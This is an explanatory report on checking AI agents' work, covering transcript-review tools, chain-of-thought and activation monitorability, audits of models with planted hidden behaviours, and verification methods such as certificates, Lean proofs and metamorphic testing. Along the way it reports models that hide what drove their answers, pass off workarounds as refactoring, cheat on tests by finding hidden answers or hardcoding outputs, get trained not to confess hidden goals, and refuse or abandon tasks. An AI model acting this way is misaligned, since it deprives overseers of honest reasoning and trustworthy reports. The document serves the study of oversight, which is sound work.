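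Joshi's result calls for particular caution because his explanations named the cause of the failure, so participants could score well by repeating it. The classifier behind the explanations identified the type of failure correctly in 26 of 32 cases. Participants' confidence rose from 3.2 to 6.1 on a 7-point scale, but every run had failed, so the study could not test whether they would wrongly accept a bad one. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with 1 planning failure among the 32 in one place and a planning failure rate of 43.8% in another.

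Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing whether people can judge correctness. Their participants had to decide whether a solution was right and, if not, find the faulty step. The best display showed the solution as a graph, with lines joining each quantity to the ones calculated from it. This was also the largest of the tests, with 125 people. But the problems came from primary-school maths and had four to seven steps. Participants could see the question beside the solution and redo each calculation, so they already had a standard to check against, and the display made it easier to apply. Of the 500 solutions in the pool, 450 had errors, so the test measures missed errors much better than false alarms.

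One bug in the *AgentStepper* study shows what a display can add. The agent tried to change some code and its tool returned a success message, but the code stayed the same. People who read the logs saw that message. People who used AgentStepper could also see a list of the actual file changes, recorded separately, and notice that the change was missing. A separate record like this would also have exposed the failed pizza order.

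This example is based on only 11 people. For each of the two bugs, three of the five people with the tool found it, compared with one of the six without. If the tool made no difference and four of the 11 would have found a bug anyway, chance would put at least three of those four in the group of five about one time in five. The tool's developers report a statistically significant difference for both bugs, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

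### Tools for people who read transcripts in bulk

Organisations that evaluate AI models have to read many runs. A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, which announced a tool called Docent. Docent and similar tools use AI to search transcripts for signs of problems. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* says the tool's uses include finding out why agents fail and catching reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to score well. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using such tools to find and fix cases of cheating.

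Reading transcripts reveals behaviour that a final score does not show. The UK's AI Security Institute found one agent that refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts. Several others often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages contained a statement that the task could not be solved. A reader can recognise a refusal by its wording without knowing the right answer, but no such wording marks a wrong assumption in an otherwise normal run.

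There appears to be no published controlled test of whether these tools make human evaluators more accurate. The AI Security Institute advises checking a sample of an automatic scanner's results against a ground truth before relying on the scanner. One person can easily do this when the question is whether an agent wrote valid code, but to do it for the aquarium passes, that person would have to find out what a five-year-old's ticket costs.

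## Can looking inside an AI system show whether its behaviour is correct?

Suppose a reviewer of the aquarium task could see inside the agent and learn that it had made up the child's ticket price. To call this a mistake, the reviewer would also need to know that the family wanted the real price. If the family had asked for a rough estimate, the guess would have been fine.

### Describing behaviour and evaluating it

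A description of a system's behaviour covers what the system computed and why. Evaluating that behaviour also requires a standard for what the system should have computed, which the description does not provide.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give an example in which both are available. They asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain a program containing a function that picks a random whole number:

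$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max}, \text{min}) = \lfloor R \times \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min}$$

$R$ is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the first term runs from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and its answer was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. They concluded that the original names had caused the error.

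The renaming experiment explains Gemma's answer, but only the arithmetic shows that the answer is wrong. If the program had returned 2 to 9, the names could have influenced the answer just as much, and it would have been right.

Looking inside an AI system is most useful when a standard for correct behaviour already exists but the monitor lacks a fact about the run. The user's instructions are often such a standard. If a user asks for a program that works in general, and the agent's reasoning shows a plan to write one that only passes the tests, the monitor can see that the plan contradicts the request without knowing how to write the program. If the agent honestly misreads a price, the error is harder to catch because the agent is still trying to do what the user asked.

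A monitor can inspect a model's chain of thought or its activations. The chain of thought is the text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. It is easy to read but may leave out factors that influenced the answer or action. The activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They produce the output, but someone has to translate them into terms people can understand.

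### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can work out what a model did from the material it sees. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues published OpenAI's method of measuring it, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. A grader supplies the true answer. The tests take three forms:

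- In an intervention test, the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- A process test uses a problem with few possible solutions, such as one that requires certain theorems, and asks which steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test asks about something the researchers can measure separately, such as whether the model's code exploits a flaw in the scoring.

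The monitor sees the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything together. Its score combines the share of positive cases it catches (the true positive rate, TPR) with the share of negative cases it clears (the true negative rate, TNR):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that always raises the alarm catches everything but clears nothing, so it scores 0. One that flips a coin scores about 0.25.

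OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most lengths of text, though the gap narrowed for longer texts. Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote less and left more of its chains of thought empty or nearly empty.

Some of the fall remained when the texts were the same length. In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that appeared unrelated to it. In impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol more openly called it a way round the constraint.

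Monitors given only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers to the health questions cited the patient's opinion more often. But monitors given everything, as OpenAI's monitors are in live use, did worse on Astra for most lengths.

OpenAI points out that, in its other tests, Astra respected safety and security restrictions more often than Sol did. Lower monitorability leaves a monitor with less evidence in runs that no test covers, though it doesn't imply worse behaviour. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

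More reasoning text would not have resolved every disagreement in these tests. One test checked whether the model got the user's permission before certain actions. When OpenAI reviewed the cases the monitor had missed, it found that the monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which file operation needed permission. In another case, the monitor was confused about whether saving a draft counted as the upload in question. Someone has to decide which actions the rule covers before the monitor's or the grader's answer can be correct.

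Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose a simpler measure. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly. The measure needs no planted hint, so developers can apply it to any chain of thought. However, a clear and complete argument could score well on both even if the model had taken its answer from a hint.

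### Does the stated reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought reveals what influenced a model's answer by adding a hint to the question, because they know what they added. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with a suggested answer, the rate across the models was 53.9%.

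These rates also depend on how the researcher defines an acknowledgement. Young cites his earlier finding that three automatic classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. The large differences between models are therefore more informative than any model's exact rate.

A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning text referred to the hint but the visible answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. The study detected references to the hint by keyword, so it may overstate how often the reasoning disclosed the hint's influence. A keyword search would count a model that mentioned a professor's opinion, dismissed it and then gave the professor's answer anyway.

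How much the chain of thought reveals also seems to depend on how hard the task is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict the model's final answer. They compared it with a monitor that read the reasoning text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose roughly in step with the monitor's.

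The researchers measured the mismatch by how differently the two accuracies rose as the text went on. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions the text was a less reliable guide to GPT-OSS than to DeepSeek-R1.

The probe predicts the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. Even with a perfect probe, a monitor would learn the model's answer early but still not know whether to accept it.

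### Translating activations into words

A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of words from an activation.

A language model passes each token of text through a series of layers. Each layer produces an activation for that token, which is a long list of numbers. The model converts only the last layer's activation directly into scores for possible next tokens. The lens estimates what the activations of earlier layers would tend to make the model output.

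1. Take the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Calculate how a small change in it would change the last layer's activations at that token and at later ones. The table of these rates of change is called the Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over token positions and over 1,000 varied prompts. This removes effects peculiar to one context:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

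3. To read a new activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$, which stands in for all the remaining layers. Then apply the model's usual last steps, which rescale the result and use a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, 3 and 1, and in the last layer the first stands for "red" and the second for "seven". Reading the activation directly would give "red". But if the later layers swap the two numbers on average, $J_\ell h_\ell$ is (1, 3). If we ignore the rescaling, the lens gives "seven" a weight of 88%.

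Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The output contained only the sentence, but the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and finally "seven". A monitor could see an intermediate result that appears nowhere in the output. If the lens had shown "eight" instead of "seven", the monitor would have recognised the mistake only by doing the calculation itself.

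The words on the list can also correspond to components of the model's activations that affect its output. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer". They replaced the soccer component with the one for rugby, and the model named rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The most useful readings for monitoring are those that conflict with the user's request. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". A user who asked for ordinary code did not ask for a trick, so the monitor can judge the model's behaviour against the request. The lens can also show that a model has detected a possible bug in code it is reading, or instructions that an attacker has planted in search results. The monitor can then investigate, although the model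 may be wrong about the bug.

The lists are easy to overinterpret. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept in the prompt can make it appear in the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. The word "trick" might therefore appear because the user asked about card tricks.

The absence of a word from the readout is also weak evidence. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the readout unless the question was about parts of speech, so the model had used the information without the lens showing it. A monitor that found no word like "guess" could not conclude that the aquarium agent had found a real ticket price. The basic lens also gives only single tokens, so even if "guess" appeared, the list would not show which price the agent had guessed.

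### Tests on models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can check whether such tools lead to the right explanation by training a behaviour into a model and asking an investigator to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models.

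An AI agent acted as the investigator. It could chat with a model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. It then made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched it.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated audit | 30.9% |
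| Varied openings, written by another model, for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tool did not use the model's internals. Tools that read or altered activations helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Even with good evidence, the investigator did not always find the right explanation. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, splits activations into features and labels them in words. The investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with this tool, compared with 1 of 16 without it. The tool was also used on a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. It picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests,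 but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

The scoring was generous, because a successful run could include nine wrong predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues could identify the right one using an answer key, which someone auditing an ordinary model would not have. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the test can't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

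Test models also need to be checked for the behaviour they are supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only 7 of the 13 passed. An investigator who failed to find the behaviour in one of the other six may have failed because the model barely showed it. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, confirmed that all the models in their main experiment showed the behaviour more strongly than the original model.

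### Behaviour that nobody planted

Methods that find planted behaviours may not find behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of it, which may make the behaviour easier to find.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three activation-reading tools on behaviours that nobody had planted, such as Gemma's mistake about the random numbers. An AI investigator looked for surprising responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. A second AI system then predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript plus the output of one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests on planted behaviours.

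The researchers' explanation is that a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt. If a model has a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept absent from the conversation. But Gemma's error came from the words "max" and "min", which were in the prompt. The tools' descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

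The result does not rule out activation-based explanations. The three tools did not include the Jacobian lens, and the predictor could not test changes to the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Some effects may also have been impossible to predict without trying the edit.

In these cases, anyone who could run the model could edit the prompt and see what changed. AI developers also use activation-reading tools on questions that no such edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for those harder cases.

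## When can a result be checked without redoing the work?

It was easy to confirm that Gemma's answer about the random numbers was wrong, because anyone can work out the range of a one-line function by hand. Most computations are far too long to work through this way. Bainbridge concluded that no operator can check a computer in real time, but this holds only if checking means making the same decisions again at the same speed.

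Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. She thought that if operators had to monitor the details, the computer should use methods and work at a rate they could follow, even when another method would be technically more efficient. An operator who disagreed with a decision could then trace the computer's steps to find where the disagreement began. But this gives up some of the speed that made the computer worth having. For some tasks, the computer can run at full speed because its result can be checked with a much shorter calculation.

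### A random test for matrix products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, a computer combines every row of the first with every column of the second, multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding up the results. Suppose a program receives $A$ and $B$ and returns $C$ as their product:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 6\\ 7 & 8\end{pmatrix} \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}19 & 22\\ 43 & 51\end{pmatrix}$$

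The last entry is wrong, since $3 \times 6 + 4 \times 8 = 50$. A monitor can discover that there is an error without computing the product, using a test devised by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. The monitor picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones, multiplies it by $B$ and then by $A$, and compares the result with $Cr$. If $C$ really is the product, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ must be equal. There are four possible columns here:

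| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

Two of the four expose the error, so one trial misses it half the time and $k$ independent trials all miss it with probability $2^{-k}$. After 20 trials, that probability is less than one in a million.

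The chance of catching an error is at least as good for larger matrices. Let $D = AB - C$, and suppose that $D$ has a nonzero entry $d$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Row $i$ of $Dr$ is then $s + d\,r_j$, where $s$ is the sum of the other terms in the row. Changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 without changing the rest of $r$ changes this sum by $d$, so it can be zero for at most one of the two choices. At least one $r$ in every such pair therefore exposes the error.

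The test saves work because it multiplies by a column instead of a whole matrix. For two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, the ordinary method takes $n^3$ multiplications, and one trial takes at most $3n^2$. With $n = 1{,}000$, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, and 20 trials take at most 60 million. Faster ways to multiply large matrices exist, but the number of multiplications in every known method still grows faster than $n^2$. The test saves nothing in the two-by-two example, where the product takes 8 multiplications and a single trial takes up to 12.

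In exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes. If the program rounds its decimals, the monitor needs a tolerance again. The columns also have to be unpredictable, because a monitor that always used (1, 0) would never detect an error in the second column of $C$, and a program designed to deceive it could put all its errors there.

No person can do 60 million multiplications in real time either, so Bainbridge was right about the unaided operator. But the test fits into a few lines of code. A person can read those lines before the run, when there is no hurry, and then run the code to do the checking.

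### Answers that come with a certificate

Many tasks have no simple test that confirms an answer without redoing the work, but the program that solves them can sometimes supply extra information that makes its answer easier to check. A certifying algorithm returns this information, called a certificate, along with its answer. A simple checker can then use the certificate to confirm that the answer is right for that particular input.

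Suppose a plant's computer calculates how many tonnes to make of two products, $x$ and $y$. The first earns \$30 a tonne and the second \$20. A tonne of either takes one hour in the reactor, which is available for 40 hours. Each tonne of the first product uses 2 tonnes of raw material, and each tonne of the second uses 1. The plant has 60 tonnes of raw material. The computer recommends 20 tonnes of each product, which earns \$1,000, and reports that no other plan earns more.

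The operator can easily confirm that the plan uses exactly 40 hours and 60 tonnes. To confirm that it is the best plan, the operator might seem to need to search through all the others. Instead, the computer supplies a certificate of two numbers, 10 and 10. The checker multiplies each limit by its number and adds them:

$$10(x + y) + 10(2x + y) = 30x + 20y \le 10 \times 40 + 10 \times 60 = 1{,}000$$

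The middle expression is the income. Every plan that respects both limits satisfies this inequality, so none can earn more than \$1,000. With thousands of products and limits, the computer may need a long search to find the plan and the certificate, but checking them still takes only multiplication and addition.

This takes less work than Bainbridge's remedy because the operator does not need to follow how the computer found the plan. But not every problem has a useful certificate. If a program returns a delivery route through 500 towns as the shortest, anyone can add up the distances, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no shorter route exists.

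### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof is a certificate too, because following an argument is usually easier than finding it, though a long one can still take experts months to follow. In a machine-checked proof, the theorem and every step of the argument are written in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that each step follows by fixed rules of logic, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

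In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes correctness on such problems as "hard to establish without expert review". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented ten results as solutions to long-standing open problems or substantial progress on them. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, far more than experts could review quickly. They came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

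The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A reader can easily miss such an error, but Lean would reject a proof containing it because the step would not follow. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

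Mathematicians have to check the results without a Lean version by reading them, and some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified. In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

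In late November, Infobae still reported that about 42% of the results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expected some of the proofs that Lean had not checked to contain errors, possibly serious ones. We can't infer how common such errors are from the three withdrawals out of 722, because nobody reports errors in a proof that nobody has read closely.

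### When nobody knows the right output

Most software is harder to check than a theorem. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. For many programs, no such procedure exists or it is too difficult to use in practice. Elaine Weyuker described this test oracle problem in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). One of her cases is a program that people write because they do not know the answer, so they have nothing to compare its output with. Another is a program with so much output that nobody can check it all.

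Weyuker considered having a second team write an independent program for the same task, so that testers could compare the two outputs. This roughly doubles the work, and both teams may misread the specification in the same way. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey of later research, Barr, Harman and colleagues point out that some behaviour, such as crashing, is wrong in almost any program, so a tester can detect it without a specification. If no automatic check is available, a person has to judge the output.

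Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, needs no correct output. The tester runs the program at least twice on related inputs and checks a relation that the outputs must satisfy. Suppose a program searches for the cheapest flight between two cities. Nobody knows the true lowest fare among thousands of combinations, but excluding an airline from the search cannot lower it:

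$$p(\text{one airline excluded}) \ge p(\text{all airlines})$$

Excluding an airline from a flight search should never lower the cheapest fare. If the program finds a lowest fare of \$410 with all airlines and \$380 with one excluded, it has a fault. Either the \$380 fare does not exist, or the first search should have found it. This relation works like the residual in a plant, except that it links the outputs of separate runs instead of measurements from a single run.

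Passing such a test is much weaker evidence of correctness than failing it is of a fault. A program that returned \$500 for every search would satisfy the relation. Testers therefore use several relations, and someone has to know the subject well enough to think of them.

The aquarium task shows what kind of error gets through. With four visits, the family saves $S(4) = 4(2a + c) - M$, where $a$ and $c$ are the adult and child ticket prices and $M$ is the cost of the passes. A monitor could ask the agent about eight visits as well and check that

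$$S(8) = 8(2a + c) - M = 2\,S(4) + M$$

With the invented prices used earlier, the correct savings are \$190 and \$630, which fit the relation because $2 \times 190 + 250 = 630$. If the agent guesses \$20 for the child's ticket instead of finding the true price of \$30, it will report savings of \$150 and \$550, which also fit. The test would detect the guess only if the guess changed between runs. If the agent guessed \$20 in the first run and \$25 in the second, it would report \$150 and \$590, and the second figure is \$40 more than the relation requires.

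Repeating a run is also impossible for many tasks people give to agents. An agent that has paid for a pizza cannot do the task again without buying another one.

### What can be wrong when the check passes

All of these methods check what a system produces, but a system can produce a correct result by unacceptable means. This hardly matters for a program that only multiplies matrices. But suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a slow database, and the monitor finds that searches now take a tenth of the time and return the right records. The agent may have achieved this by switching off the log of who has read customers' files. In a real case, GPT-5.6 Sol found the expected answer to one of METR's tasks in source code that was supposed to be hidden, and a monitor that compared only the answers would have passed that run.

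The monitor could also check that the log is still on. But someone would have to think of the log beforehand, and an agent with access to many tools can do damage in more ways than anyone will list. Some damage, such as a leaked password, leaves the final state of the system unchanged.

A valid proof can also establish the wrong property. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list has this property too. The programmer also has to prove that the output contains the same items as the input, and Lean cannot detect that this requirement is missing.

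The same difficulty has come up with OpenAI's most prominent results. In September 2026 the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem has been proved, but Lean has not checked the proof in the paper.

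In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, which was supposed to settle part of another prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the result is a form of "weak existence", which the official problem description excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but its central objection rests on a quoted passage that readers can look up. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the same critic writes that the physicists reviewing the work mainly checked whether the Lean version matched the claims in ordinary language. That check would catch a mismatch like the one Hansen found, but it would not show whether the claims answer the prize committee's question.

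Software tests can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, each with tests to check whether an AI system's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. In at least 82 of them (59.4%), defective tests rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description doesn't mention.

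The auditors chose problems that models often failed, where tests that reject correct solutions are more common, so the proportion of defective problems in the whole set is probably lower. It is still at least 16%, which is what it would be if the other 362 problems had no defects. The audit is much less informative about tests that are too lenient, because those accept wrong solutions and so are more likely to be among the problems that models appeared to solve. Lenient tests matter for monitoring because a change to a program can pass all the existing tests and still be wrong.

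### The conditions for a cheap check

A person with a suitable checking program can verify a faster computer's work, contrary to Bainbridge's premise, if the task meets these conditions:

1. Someone can state exactly what counts as a correct result, and the statement covers what people want from it. The proof about the sorting program fails here.
2. The checker needs only the problem, the result and perhaps a certificate. The aquarium task fails because the checker also needs the price of a child's ticket, and the only price it has may be the agent's guess.
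3. Checking takes much less work than producing the result, and it finishes before anyone has to act on the result. A laboratory test of a finished batch comes too late to save that batch.
4. The checker does not share the system's mistakes, and it is simple enough for people to examine in advance.
5. Everything that matters is in the result, or the system works somewhere it can do no harm along the way.

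The fully specified decisions Bainbridge describes do better on this list than most of the tasks people now give AI agents, because a checking program needs an exact specification. The plant's computer can attach its two numbers to every production plan, so the operator can have proof within a second that the plan is the best one under the stated limits. But if a faulty gauge had reported 60 tonnes of raw material when there were only 50, the proof would still be valid, and the plant would run out before it finished the plan.

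## Can another AI system do the monitoring?

Many tasks people give AI agents fail at least one of those conditions, so no simple program can confirm the result. A second AI system can still read the run and give an opinion. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) say in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that asking a language model whether a run succeeded is the most common way to monitor a deployed agent.

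### What the monitor compares the run with

The monitor usually receives the user's request and the trace as text. When the trace is very long, software may condense it first. *DeFA* (2026) describes a method for explaining failed runs. The method summarises the trace segment by segment and draws a graph of how suspected errors led to one another. A language model then reads the summaries, the graph and the full text of the suspected steps. It can find an error in any other step only if the error appears in the summaries.

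To judge what it reads, the monitor needs a standard to compare it with. The standard may come from the task text. For example, if the user asked the agent to keep all saved data, deleting a file is a mistake. It may also come from a written policy, such as a shop's rules on how much to refund for a late delivery. If neither covers the case, the monitor can rely only on its own judgement, acquired in training, of how such a task should go.

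A language model's verdict can be close to useless when the model has no examples to work from. Naagarajan and Streif used runs from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and success depends on the final state of a database. They asked the language model Mistral-24B to judge the runs without examples, and it labelled 99% of them as failures. Most of those labels were correct, because 596 of the 660 runs had failed, but they hardly helped to identify the 64 that had succeeded.

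The researchers therefore also examined the probability of failure the model assigned to each run. They measured its performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would score 0.5, Mistral-24B scored 0.433, and counting the steps in each run scored 0.716. The text may contain little evidence of failure, because a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human as an abandoned one. This was one fairly small model with one prompt, but Naagarajan and Streif cite research by Advani in which five models, each prompted in five ways, never scored above 0.65 on a newer version of the test.

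Their own monitor takes its referent from past successful runs, much as Nomikos and MacGregor's charts did for batches. It reads the agent's activation $h_t$, a list of $d$ numbers, just before each step $t$ and measures how unusual it is:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations of those numbers in successful runs. The run's score is its largest $z_t$. This score had an AUROC of 0.787, which fell to 0.624 for failures where no tool reported an error.

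Even the better figure leaves a reviewer with many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs fail and the monitor has a false-positive rate of 10%. Naagarajan and Streif's results imply that it would flag about 6 of the 10 failures, along with 99 successful runs. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace their review.

### Someone has to know that the monitor is right

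People need to know how often a monitor approves bad runs before they rely on its approval. To measure this, they must compare its verdicts with correct ones. If another AI system supplies the correct verdicts, they need to know how often that system is wrong, and so on without end. Bainbridge raised the first step of this regress when she asked how operators could check a computer that generates their target values.

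A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each monitor misses 20% of bad runs and their misses are independent, only 4% of bad runs get past both. If they miss the same runs, 20% still get past both, and the monitors' agreement makes those runs look safer than they are.

The regress of AI systems checking AI systems stops where people can establish the right answer without one. In τ-bench, the database shows whether the agent made the correct booking. Naagarajan and Streif's activation monitor also depends on such knowledge, because someone has to recognise the successful runs it uses as a reference. If a task has no record of the right answer, people can only offer opinions about how accurate the monitor is.

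### Naming the step that ruined a run

To repair an agent, developers need to find where a failed run went wrong, a task researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. A monitor's step accuracy is $P(\hat{e} = e)$, the share of runs in which the step it identifies, $\hat{e}$, matches the labelled mistake step, $e$.

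The label is usually a person's opinion. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the task with Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. Under its guide, labellers choose one agent and one step, and "allow for some subjectivity". They must choose an agent even if none made an obvious mistake.

Experts working separately often disagree about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step they thought had caused failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different ideas of how a run should have gone. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another is happy for them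 to start by writing code. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may only mean that one was stricter than another.

Other benchmarks remove disagreement to get a single label. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) had three annotators discuss each run until they all agreed, but people can agree on one answer after discussion even if several were reasonable. *ReCast* (2026) had three AI models vote on the causes of 1,496 failures. The models were unanimous on 766 and split two to one on 346, and people settled the other 384. A high score on the 1,112 failures settled by the models shows that a diagnoser agrees with other AI models, whose judgments also need checking.

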